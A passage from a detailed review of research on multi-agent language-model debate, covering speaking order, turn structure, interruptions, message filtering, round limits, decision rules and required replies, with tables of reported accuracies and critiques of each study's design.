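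|---|---|---|
| Sequential, strong agent first | First weak agent: B 3, A 1. Second weak agent: B 4, A 1 | B, unanimously |
| Sequential, strong agent last | Strong agent: A 4, B 1 | A, unanimously |
| Simultaneous, strong agent's message last in the prompt | Each weak agent: B 3, A 2. Strong agent: A 4, B 1 | B, by two votes to one |
| Simultaneous, strong agent's message first in the prompt | Each weak agent: A 4, B 1. Strong agent: A 4, B 1 | A, unanimously |

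The first speaker wins in the first two rows, and the final message wins in the last two. Neither experiment tests whether real agents follow such a rule. The table only shows that "speak first" and "appear last" are compatible advice.

Putting the correct answer last requires knowing which answer is correct, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting last the answer that agrees most with the others. This helped much less than putting the correct answer last. On the logic puzzles, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 72.0%. A small distilled DeepSeek model rose from 76.0% to 85.2%, but its majority vote without debate had reached 86.8%. Ordering by agreement gives extra weight to the answer that most agents hold, as a majority vote already does.

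### Simultaneous and sequential turns in moral dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen changed whether agents see each other's verdicts before giving their own. Their results for GPT-4.1, which hardly ever revised its verdict with simultaneous turns but conformed with sequential ones, look odd until one separates two tendencies: sticking to one's own earlier verdict and following other people's. They estimated both with a statistical model. For agent model $m$ and dilemma $d$, each possible verdict $v$ gets a score

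$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m s_v + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n^{\text{prev}}_v + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n^{\text{within}}_v,$$

and a higher score means a higher probability of choosing that verdict. The first two terms capture how much the model favours the verdict in general and how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The indicator $s_v$ is 1 if the agent itself gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The last two terms count how often the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and in the current one. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient tells us by how much each such event multiplies the odds of the verdict.

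| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas with a revised verdict, simultaneous turns | 0.6–3.1% | 28.2–34.1% | 33.3–41.2% |
| Odds multiplier, own verdict in the previous round | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Odds multiplier, each appearance in earlier rounds | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Odds multiplier, each appearance in the current round | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 readily follows others until it gives its own verdict, then sticks to that verdict. It therefore looks stubborn when turns are simultaneous, because it always commits before reading the other agents' answers, and conformist when it writes second. The strong agent in the machine-key debate also gave up its answer before it had committed to one. Collecting a private answer from every agent before they write in turn might therefore weaken the first speaker's advantage, although neither study tries this.

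When Claude wrote first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 wrote first, only 40% did. The two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have pushed Claude away from it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found a similar tendency in DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested separately. Each earlier appearance of a verdict in the current round roughly halved the model's odds of giving that verdict.

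Order also affected who got the blame. In debates among all three models, the agents reached consensus on virtually every dilemma. GPT-4.1 tends to clear the person who describes the dilemma. When it wrote first and Claude third, the agents cleared that person in over 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude wrote second.

These differences between models limit how far the first-speaker effect generalises. Both strong models in Xu and colleagues' experiment are Gemini models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the models here that conform within a round. A strong agent built on a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.2 might lose much less influence by writing last. However, the models here are older, and none is a reasoning model.

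Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried to change the agents' behaviour under simultaneous turns by giving them different goals. Asking agents to value consensus as much as correctness made all three models revise their verdicts more often, but agreement did not increase because agents often moved to different verdicts. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible of the three under this instruction. Telling agents to prioritise convincing their opponent reduced both revision and agreement.

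### Agreement that needs no persuasion

Zargari Marandi's inflation-forecasting experiment allows a similar comparison for numerical answers. He tested isolated agents, the procedure in which one agent was silenced based on a judge model's ranking, and two procedures in which every agent kept writing. In one of these two, agents read only the messages already written in the current round, and in the other, only those from the previous round. He counted a message as referring to a peer if it named another agent together with a word such as "agree" or "challenge". He also measured how much the agents' vocabulary differed.

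| Procedure | Messages that refer to a peer | Difference in vocabulary | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round visible | 32.0% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Previous round visible | 28.2% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Previous round visible, lowest-ranked agent silent | 25.6% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| No messages visible | n/a | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Agents that could read each other used more similar words than isolated agents, and the difference is statistically reliable for all three procedures. The evidence that visibility affects convergence is weaker, because neither of the two procedures in which every agent kept writing differs significantly from isolation on that measure.

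The isolated agents' score of 0.33 looks surprisingly high until one sees how the measure works. Convergence is one minus the ratio of the final variance to the initial variance, and any negative value counts as zero. If the forecasts happen to move apart, the score is therefore zero, but if they happen to move closer together, the score is positive. Random variation alone produces a positive average. Suppose three agents draw new forecasts in each round from the same normal distribution and ignore everything they read. The ratio $R$ of the two variances then has the density $1/(1+R)^2$, and the expected score is

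$$\int_0^1 \frac{1-R}{(1+R)^2}\,dR = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31.$$

That is almost exactly what the isolated agents scored.

By the same calculation, if the final variance uses only the two remaining forecasts, silencing one agent at random would raise the expected score to between 0.42 and 0.46, depending on the program's variance formula. Silencing alone could therefore account for between a third and a half of this procedure's lead over isolated agents.

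It could account for more if the judge tends to rank the outlier last. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and no agent changes its forecast. Dropping the third forecast reduces the variance from 0.07 to 0.005, for a convergence score of 0.93. Measuring how much of the reported 0.65 comes from debate would require an arm that silences the same agent without letting the others read any messages, or one that ranks the agents but lets them all keep writing.

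### Agents that may interrupt

All the procedures so far let an agent finish its message. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) released messages one sentence at a time and let other agents interrupt. After each sentence, every listener wrote a short private plan with its current answer, its choice to listen or interrupt, and an urgency score from 0 to 9. The interrupter with the highest score took over, and the program discarded the rest of the interrupted message. If no agent chose to speak, a silent turn followed. The debate ended after 500 tokens of public text, and the majority answer became the final answer.

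They compared this with a fixed order and with a "dynamic" order, in which urgency determined who spoke next but everyone could finish. The agents, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, started each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions with stored answers, so every procedure began with the same mix of right and wrong answers. The last column below shows what a majority vote on those first answers would score, which follows from the set-up.

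| First answers | Fixed order | Dynamic order | Interruptions allowed | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% | 0% |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 100% |

Agents did better with interruptions than under either of the other procedures in both settings, and differences of five or six points on this many questions are unlikely to be due to chance. Interruptions also corrected listeners about twice as often as they misled them. When one of three agents was right at the start, 15.2% of interruptions moved a listener from a wrong answer to the interrupter's right one, and 7.1% did the reverse. Late interruptions were less useful. After about 300 tokens, interrupters with a wrong answer were sometimes more successful at persuading a listener than those with the right one.

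The fixed order is a poor baseline because an agent with a wrong answer always spoke first. Given what Xu and colleagues found, that is close to the worst order, and a shuffled order would probably have narrowed the gap. The dynamic order is a fairer comparison, but the right to interrupt is not the only difference. Agents that reconsider after every sentence also write many more private plans than agents that reconsider after every message, and the 500-token limit applies only to public text, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

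No procedure in the table is better than voting in every case. When two of three agents started with the right answer, even the interruptible debate lost about a fifth of the questions that a vote would have got right. If the percentages held for any mixture of the two settings, voting would be more accurate than the interruptible debate once more than about 70% of split questions started with a correct majority. The questions were also selected because the model often answered them both ways, and correct majorities are more common on easier questions.

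### Showing agents only some of the messages

Limiting what agents read saves tokens and might stop a majority from drowning out a better answer. In Choi and colleagues' tests, agents that read only some of the others' responses scored about the same as agents that read all of them. But those agents always read responses from the same neighbours, regardless of content. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead chose messages by content. Before each new round, an extra language model call picks the responses that differ most from each other and from the majority answer, and the program forwards them unchanged.

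For example, if three agents answer A, A and B, the two A agents read only the argument for B. The B agent reads everything, since removing the repeated A would leave it with nothing new.

The case for doing this starts from the cost of repetition. Suppose $N$ responses are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging them is then only as informative as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

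independent responses. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 responses, and no number of additional agents can raise it above 2. The formula explains why more copies of a model add so little, but it doesn't show that hiding some of their responses helps. Leaving out a repeated answer adds no information. It only gives the remaining answers more weight, including wrong ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models on six benchmarks, and Choi and colleagues had also used most of the benchmarks. Agents in the filter arm also saw a confidence score for each response and the result of the last vote. Separate arms tested each of these additions without the filter. The table shows average accuracy.

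| What agents see | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority vote) | 49.9% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| All responses | 52.9% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| The more confident half | 52.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| All responses, with confidence scores | 51.5% | 54.6% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| All responses, with the last vote | 54.1% | 57.3% | 71.7% | 68.1% |
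| Selected disagreeing responses, with both additions | 55.9% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 71.1% |

Showing the selected responses gave the highest average for every model, between one and six points above voting. Ordinary debate did worse than this in most comparisons with voting. Selecting by confidence did worse than showing everything for three of the four models, perhaps because small models are often confident when they are wrong.

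In the martingale model, agents count answers and ignore arguments, so drawing attention to the minority does no good on average if the majority is right more often than not. A real benefit from selecting disagreement would therefore suggest that agents judge some of the arguments they read. The result doesn't establish this, because no arm in the table uses the filter without the confidence scores and the vote, and the filter adds a model call before each new round that a plain vote doesn't need.

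What agents see can affect accuracy only if they change their answers after reading it, and in some recent experiments they rarely do. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that across six settings, agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Three-agent debates were longer than two-agent debates, and each agent read two peers instead of one, but agents changed their answers no more often.

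## Limits on rounds and length, and rules for ending a debate

Every extra round gives agents another chance to change their answers, for better or worse. A limit might help by ending the debate before agents repeat themselves, lose sight of the question or give in to the majority. It might also silence an agent that would have found its mistake one round later. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many answers are already right. Suppose a share $a$ of answers is right, and in the next round agents correct a share $c$ of the wrong answers and abandon a share $s$ of the right ones. The new accuracy is

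$$a' = a + (1-a)c - as,$$

so another round helps only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For debate to raise accuracy, $c$ only has to be larger than $s$ when accuracy is 50%, but more than four times as large when it is 80%. A debate that starts with mostly right answers can therefore lose accuracy even if its agents are fairly good at spotting errors.

### Problem drift

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert personas debate and vote on a solution after each round. The agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, but the debates continued for seven.

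"Problem drift" refers to a decline in a debate's score as agents move away from the original task. If $M_r$ is the score of the solution after round $r$, the "focus" of that round is $M_r - M_{r-1}$. Over seven rounds, these differences add up to $M_7 - M_1$, so a debate has drifted overall if its last solution scores lower than its first. Because the measure only tracks the score, an agent that sticks to the question but makes an arithmetic error also counts as drifting.

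On three writing tasks (translation, summarising and paraphrasing), between 75% and 89% of debates drifted at some point. The score there measures similarity to a reference text, so a single worse choice of words is enough. On six multiple-choice tests, where an answer is either right or wrong, the figure was 7% to 16%. The counts for those tests give the following rates:

| Test | Right after round 1 | Wrong answers corrected by round 7 | Right answers lost by round 7 | Change in accuracy (points) |
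|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 78.0% | 17.0% | 7.4% | −2.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 75.2% | 15.3% | 6.3% | −0.9 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 72.3% | 20.5% | 11.3% | −2.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 72.0% | 24.2% | 11.9% | −1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 60.3% | 10.1% | 14.4% | −4.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.9% | 14.0% | 20.8% | −0.6 |

On StrategyQA, the agents corrected wrong answers at more than twice the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still fell because far more of the answers were right to begin with. The drop on GPQA amounts to only four debates out of 677, but the drop on MMLU-Pro (52 out of 1,119) is hard to attribute to chance.

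Becker and colleagues argue against stopping after round 1, because 4% to 38% of debates, depending on the task, improved later. But on all ten of their tasks, more debates got worse than got better. Continuing helps only if a program can distinguish the two kinds, which proved difficult. They had a copy of the same model compare consecutive solutions and raise an alarm if the debate seemed to be drifting. On MMLU-Pro, the copy detected 57% of drift, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Regenerating a round after each alarm reduced the loss over seven rounds from 4.65 points to 2.59, so the debates were still less accurate than after round 1.

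Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could give each several labels. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis, in 43. Logical errors and gaps in knowledge each appeared in 28. A score can fall only if the solution changes, so repetition alone can't lower it. Becker and colleagues suggest that once agents have converged and the discussion is redundant, they start proposing small changes that make the solution worse. If so, much of the damage comes from a rule that forces agents to continue after they agree, and the results are weaker evidence about debates in which they still disagree.

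*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a legal debate. Three agents had to decide whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supports the statement that someone who holds land as a pledge pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In round 1, all three correctly said yes. In round 2, one agent objected that the article does not mention contracts. The other two accepted the objection, and the debate ended with a unanimous wrong answer.

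### Tests of longer and shorter debates

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, had pairs of small models judge whether the behaviour in about 2,600 short stories was acceptable in a given country. Each prompt included the relevant social norm. The two agents answered, exchanged feedback and answered again, and a larger model decided if they still disagreed. With one pair, they varied the number of exchanges:

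| Exchanges of feedback | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Final decision | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

A single exchange scored highest, but it beat five exchanges by only about five stories. The standard error of each final score is roughly 0.8 points, so this is evidence that longer debate didn't help, but hardly any evidence that it did harm. Of the two agents, Llama-3 lost accuracy as debates got longer, mainly because it sometimes got stuck in loops, while Gemma-2 gained slightly. The larger model that settled disagreements scored 79.2% without any debate, which may explain why the accuracy of the final decision barely changes.

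*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten on StrategyQA. Accuracy declined slightly, apart from an unexplained jump at round ten. The *L-MAD* experiments with Qwen3-8B also found a decline between one and five rounds. In both studies, adding agents raised accuracy slightly. These trends are straight lines fitted to a handful of points, so I would treat the slopes as weak evidence, but none of the tests shows a steady gain from longer debate.

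Kaesberg and colleagues also added a final check that let agents challenge the group's solution and propose another. When the experimenters planted a wrong solution, agents challenged it 75% of the time. But when agents challenged the group's own solutions, their replacements were no better overall. On StrategyQA and a reading-comprehension test, the replacements made the result worse in 3% of cases.

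### Ending with a vote or with consensus

The main experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules, using three agents with expert personas. Under the three consensus rules, agents kept refining a shared solution until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents could keep several solutions and voted on them after three rounds of discussion. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked. A tie led to another round, and no debate went beyond five rounds.

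The voting column below excludes approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of debates because agents tended to approve everything. The agents were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the single agent reasoned step by step.

| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2% | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
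| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 53.8% | 56.7% | 43.6% |
| StrategyQA | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5% | 54.8% | 28.4% |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. They suggest that consensus makes agents check each other's facts, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning.

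The conclusion about reasoning is weaker than the average implies. About two thirds of the lead comes from the murder mysteries, where the 8B model often failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or under consensus. The 70B model followed the prompt, and the large gap disappeared. StrategyQA showed no difference. The remaining difference is in reading comprehension, where voting did better on questions the text answers and consensus did better on questions it doesn't.

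Two of the consensus rules give an idea of the noise in the knowledge results. One requires more than half of the agents to agree, and the other more than 66%. With three agents, two are enough for either rule, so the rules should behave identically, but their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the test. For comparison, consensus leads on knowledge tests by 1.3 to 4.9 points.

Debates decided by consensus were also shorter, averaging 1.42 rounds, while those decided by voting averaged 3.38 because agents could not vote earlier. Some of the advantage of consensus on knowledge tests may therefore come from stopping sooner. An experiment that allowed a vote after the first round would help settle this.

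The *L-MAD* experiments compared consensus with ranked voting on 264 questions about the Japanese Civil Code. They again used three personas and held a vote only after a fixed discussion. The consensus rule first required unanimity, then accepted a two-thirds majority when the debate reached its limit.

| Model | Vote on three separate answers | Debate ending in consensus | Debate ending in a ranked vote |
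|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Voting did better with the two small models, and consensus did better with the two large ones. This may be because small models give in too easily when a rule requires agreement, whereas larger ones find real errors. But the comparison covers only four models, with gaps of two to four points and so few questions that chance could explain some of the gaps. Kaesberg and colleagues would recommend voting for this task because it consists of reasoning from a supplied text, but that advice doesn't hold for the larger models here.

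For some models, whether they debated at all mattered more than the decision rule. Both kinds of debate were less accurate than separate answers for Llama, but more accurate for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B. Voting on separate answers was probably less accurate than it could have been, because at a sampling temperature of 0.1 a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

### Keeping first answers independent

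In the standard set-up used by Kaesberg and colleagues, the first agent proposes a solution and the others tend to refine it. The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution before any discussion. Each agent therefore commits to an answer before it reads the first speaker's, which is close to the remedy suggested by the experiments on speaking order. Collective Improvement also starts with independent drafts but removes the discussion. Agents see only the solutions from the previous round and revise their own, which closely resembles the simultaneous debate of Du and colleagues.

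| Change to the procedure (StrategyQA) | Change in accuracy (points) | Similarity of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.888 |
| All-Agents Drafting | +3.3 | 0.870 |
| Collective Improvement | +7.4 | 0.845 |
| Prompt to be critical | +1.1 | 0.843 |
| Share reasoning but not solutions | −6.4 | 0.916 |

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the critical prompt made answers just as varied as Collective Improvement did but gained only about a point. Only the two successful changes had agents form their first answers without reading anyone else's. Hiding solutions during the discussion made answers more alike and less accurate, though it might be expected to reduce conformity. These results all come from a single benchmark, so they don't support recommending both methods as widely as Kaesberg and colleagues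 do.

### Starting and stopping only when needed

A fixed limit is the same for easy and hard questions. An adaptive rule is meant to use rounds only where they might help, by determining either whether a debate starts or when it ends.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) analyses a rule of the first sort. A leading agent answers alone, and the other agents join in only if its answer seems uncertain. If a single answer takes $C_1$ units of computation, a debate adds $C_2$, and the leader is uncertain on a share $q$ of questions, the expected computation falls from $C_1 + C_2$ to $C_1 + qC_2$. With $q = 0.3$, the rule saves 70% of the computation that debate adds. The gain in accuracy depends on the assumption that, when the leader is unsure, another agent has the right answer often enough. If the leader is confident but wrong, no debate takes place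 to correct it. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's rule, which started a debate only when three votes all differed, had a similar problem. It skipped debate on most of the questions where debate would have corrected the answer.

Agreement is the most common signal to stop a debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) also ends an exchange when two agents keep swapping answers (one moves from A to B while the other moves from B to A) or when each keeps repeating its own. The question then passes to another stage. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a model score the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. It then applies a sequential test, a statistical method that checks after each new observation whether there is enough evidence to stop. The test's guarantees limit errors in judging whether the agents have converged, but they don't cover whether the agents' answer is correct.

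*L-MAD* recommends stopping as soon as agents are unanimous, which would have kept the right answer in the debate about the pledge, but it does not test this rule. For models it describes as mid-tier, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, no better than guessing on a yes/no question. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign, but stopping there would make a wrong answer final on about 30% of these models' unanimous questions.

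Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, compared adaptive stopping with a simple fixed limit. Eight copies of GPT-4o mini answered independently, and in every later round each read the responses of two randomly chosen peers. One adaptive rule stopped when the majority answer was stable. The other also required low uncertainty, measured as

$$U_t = \frac{H_t}{2\log n} + \frac{m_t}{2n},$$

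where $n$ is the number of agents, $m_t$ is how many changed their answer in round $t$, and the entropy $H_t$ measures how widely their answers are spread. If six of eight agents answer A, two answer B and one has just switched, $U_t$ is about 0.20, below the threshold of one third.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |
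| After 3 rounds | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Stable majority | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| Stable majority and low uncertainty | 77.2% | 18,600 |

All three shorter procedures used at most a third of the tokens of the full debate, with about the same accuracy. Few researchers run 14 rounds, so the savings would usually be smaller in practice. The adaptive rule with the uncertainty condition had little chance of using fewer tokens than the fixed limit, because it required two stable steps in a row and so could not stop before round 3.

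Adaptive stopping may be more useful when a trained model, rather than a majority vote, picks the final answer. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate moderator model to read each round of a two-agent debate and either continue it or stop and give an answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, majority voting averaged 52.0% across five benchmarks with ordinary debate and 52.3% when the moderator chose when to stop. When the moderator chose only the answer, after three fixed rounds, the average was 51.9%. When it chose both, the average was 57.3%.

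The training helps explain why the two jobs work better together. It rewarded the moderator for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer. With two debaters, that answer may have only one supporter, so a vote can't reliably choose it.

### Separating rounds, tokens and time

Stopping early saves tokens, but the saving does not itself change accuracy. Wang and colleagues show this most clearly in a test on four models, where they ran every debate for 14 rounds and then checked the majority answer after round 3. The messages up to that point were identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from the later rounds.

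For GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the test, the earlier answer was more accurate on all three benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4 points. For GPT-4.1 on grade-school maths, it was less accurate (91.3% against 96.0%), so some later corrections improved accuracy. Most of the published averages are multiples of two thirds of a point, which would fit three runs of 50 questions. If that is the sample, GPT-4.1's loss is seven answers out of 150. The reduction in tokens was much more consistent, at 68% to 81% in every comparison.

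A cap on tokens works differently because it changes what agents write. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, a limit of 350 tokens per turn cut off most of the answers that one model wrote after reading its peers' answers. Even with the right number of rounds, a low score under such a cap may reflect unfinished reasoning.

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend adding agents, but this can increase the amount of reading faster than adding rounds does. If every agent reads every other agent's latest message in each round, the total reading grows roughly with $Tn^2$ for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, so doubling the agents quadruples it, while doubling the rounds only doubles it. A fair test would compare a few agents over many rounds with many agents over few rounds, using the same total number of tokens.

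None of these experiments sets a time limit or varies how much agents may write in a turn while keeping everything else the same. Ki and colleagues asked for fewer than three sentences per message, but they did so throughout. Limits on rounds are therefore the nearest evidence on time limits, but they leave out how a known deadline can change the way people argue. Wang and colleagues applied their cutoffs afterwards, to debates that had continued for another eleven rounds, so the agents could not have reacted to the limit.

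## Requiring agents to answer opposing arguments

Most of the procedures described so far allow an agent to ignore an opposing argument, or to give up a right answer without saying why. Rules for forced engagement are meant to prevent both.

### How debates lose right answers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that abandon right answers to fit in with other agents. They define this sycophancy as excessive agreement with another agent, where harmony takes priority over the agent's own task. Nobody can observe an agent's priorities directly, so they had GPT-5-mini rate how far each revised answer merely echoed the others.

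They also measured "disagreement collapse" in debates where the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right. Such a debate collapses unless every agent ends with the right answer. The table shows the results for Du and colleagues' design on MMLU-Pro and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

| Team | MMLU-Pro, one agent | MMLU-Pro, debate | Collapse | CommonsenseQA, one agent | CommonsenseQA, debate | Collapse |
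|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Two Llama-3.3-70B | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Three Qwen3-32B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| Three Llama-3.3-70B | 62.9% | 65.2% | 36.6% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% |

The collapse rate exaggerates conformity because it includes debates in which no agent gives way. A debate counts as a collapse when two agents both keep their first answers, or when three agents end two to one in favour of the right answer, even though a vote would then be correct. A team that never changed an answer would score 100%, so the high rates for pairs could reflect agents keeping their first answers, conformity or both.

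*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) has more direct evidence. Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. However, that could be because most answers were right to begin with.

Other studies suggest that social pressure plays a part. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes minority agents that drop their own reasoning to join the majority, and its remedy is to choose which agents read each other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents they were on good terms sometimes made consensus more frequent but less accurate.

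### What a required reply might add

In the download question, two agents answer 120 minutes because they forget that the restart wipes out the first 80 GB, and one correctly answers 160. A rule that makes agents answer each other's arguments could help in several ways:

- It could force a check on the disputed step. An agent that wants to reject 160 has to say something about the lost 80 GB.
- It could stop agents from changing sides without a reason. The agent with 160 would have to find a mistake in its own working before it joined the other two.
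- It could get the minority a hearing. Both agents with 120 would have to respond to the one argument against them, however outnumbered it is.
- It could make claims definite enough to refute. "The restart causes a delay" is too vague to check, while "the download starts again from 0 GB" is either true or false.

Giving the minority a hearing should make agents change their answers more often, while requiring reasons should make them change less often. Neither is enough to raise accuracy, because, as with extra rounds, accuracy rises only if agents correct more wrong answers than they abandon right ones. Suppose 80% of answers start out right, and agents correct 30% of the wrong ones and abandon 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points. A rule that halved both kinds of change would only reduce the loss to one point, while a rule that halved only the changes from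 right to wrong would produce a two-point gain. The important question is therefore whether required replies make agents better at changing wrong answers while keeping right ones.

### The Grounded Debate Protocol

The most detailed test of a required reply comes from Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol. Each agent writes its reasoning in labelled fields. A CLAIM is a single medical statement that could be false. A GROUND is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. After reading the other agents' answers, each agent adds a STANCE towards another agent's claim (AGREE, DISAGREE or EXTEND) and justifies it in one sentence. An agent that disagrees must also give a ground for doing so.

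A worked example in their paper asks for the best first treatment for a patient whose fasting blood glucose has twice measured 140 mg/dL. The right answer is the drug metformin. Two agents reach it under both procedures, as summarised here:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The glucose level fits diabetes, so metformin seems appropriate. Agrees with B's reasoning. | The clinical picture and A's analysis support metformin. |
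| CLAIM | 140 mg/dL meets the criteria for type 2 diabetes. | Metformin is the right first drug for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. |
| GROUND | Two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm diabetes under a US guideline. | The same guideline recommends metformin first, for its effectiveness and safety. |
| STANCE | Disagrees with B about insulin, which is not a first treatment in uncomplicated cases. | Agrees with A's diagnosis and reaffirms metformin over insulin. |

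In free text, each agent relies on the other's reasoning and neither supplies much of its own. The required form gives a reader specific facts to check, but it does not guarantee that the agents answer each other. For example, agent A objects to insulin, but agent B "reaffirms" metformin. Either A is arguing against something B never proposed, or B has changed its answer without saying so.

The main experiment used three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions from MedQA, the exam-style test, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options and is much harder. Wang and Yang compared their procedure with free-form debate and an independent vote.

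Their main outcome is how closely the reasoning of agreeing agents matches. A program splits each response into steps and compares each step $r$ with every step $r'$ of another agent that gave the same answer:

$$\text{align}(r, r') = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the steps probably contradict each other,} \\ \cos(e_r, e_{r'}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $e_r$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the step, and the cosine is close to 1 when two steps mean similar things. The program takes each step's highest cosine, averages these values and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1.

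| | MedQA, alignment | MedQA, no majority | MedThink-Bench, alignment | MedThink-Bench, no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0.895 | 0.0% | 0.895 | 5.8% |
| Free-form, before the exchange | 0.895 | 0.4% | 0.896 | 5.6% |
| Free-form, after the exchange | 0.892 | 15.2% | 0.881 | 14.2% |
| Grounded, before the exchange | 0.912 | 0.6% | 0.912 | 5.2% |
| Grounded, after the exchange | 0.952 | 0.4% | 0.953 | 0.4% |

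Wang and Yang measure the effect in two parts with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Before any exchange, agents that wrote claims and grounds were already more aligned than agents in the independent vote ($d = 0.62$ on MedQA). The exchange with required stances then raised alignment much further ($d = 1.51$).

They attribute the second effect mainly to the stances, but the design doesn't isolate them. Between the two measurements, agents also read each other's answers for the first time and received a rule against changing sides without a good reason. Reading alone is an unlikely explanation, since free-form agents also read each other's answers and their alignment fell slightly. Still, showing what the stances add would require another arm in which agents exchanged claims and grounds without stances.

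The similarity measure may also favour required stances, because an agent that has to comment on another's claim will tend to repeat its words, which makes the two texts more similar even if the comment is empty. Wang and Yang removed the field labels from the text and found that the effect shrank by only 6% to 10%, but this leaves the repeated claims in place. Comparing the agents' reasoning with steps written by medical experts gives better evidence. At least one agent's reasoning covered 80.2% of the experts' steps after free-form debate and 85.6% after grounded debate, but 88.8% when the agents voted without any exchange. Required stances therefore seem to reduce the loss of coverage from debating, but not eliminate it.

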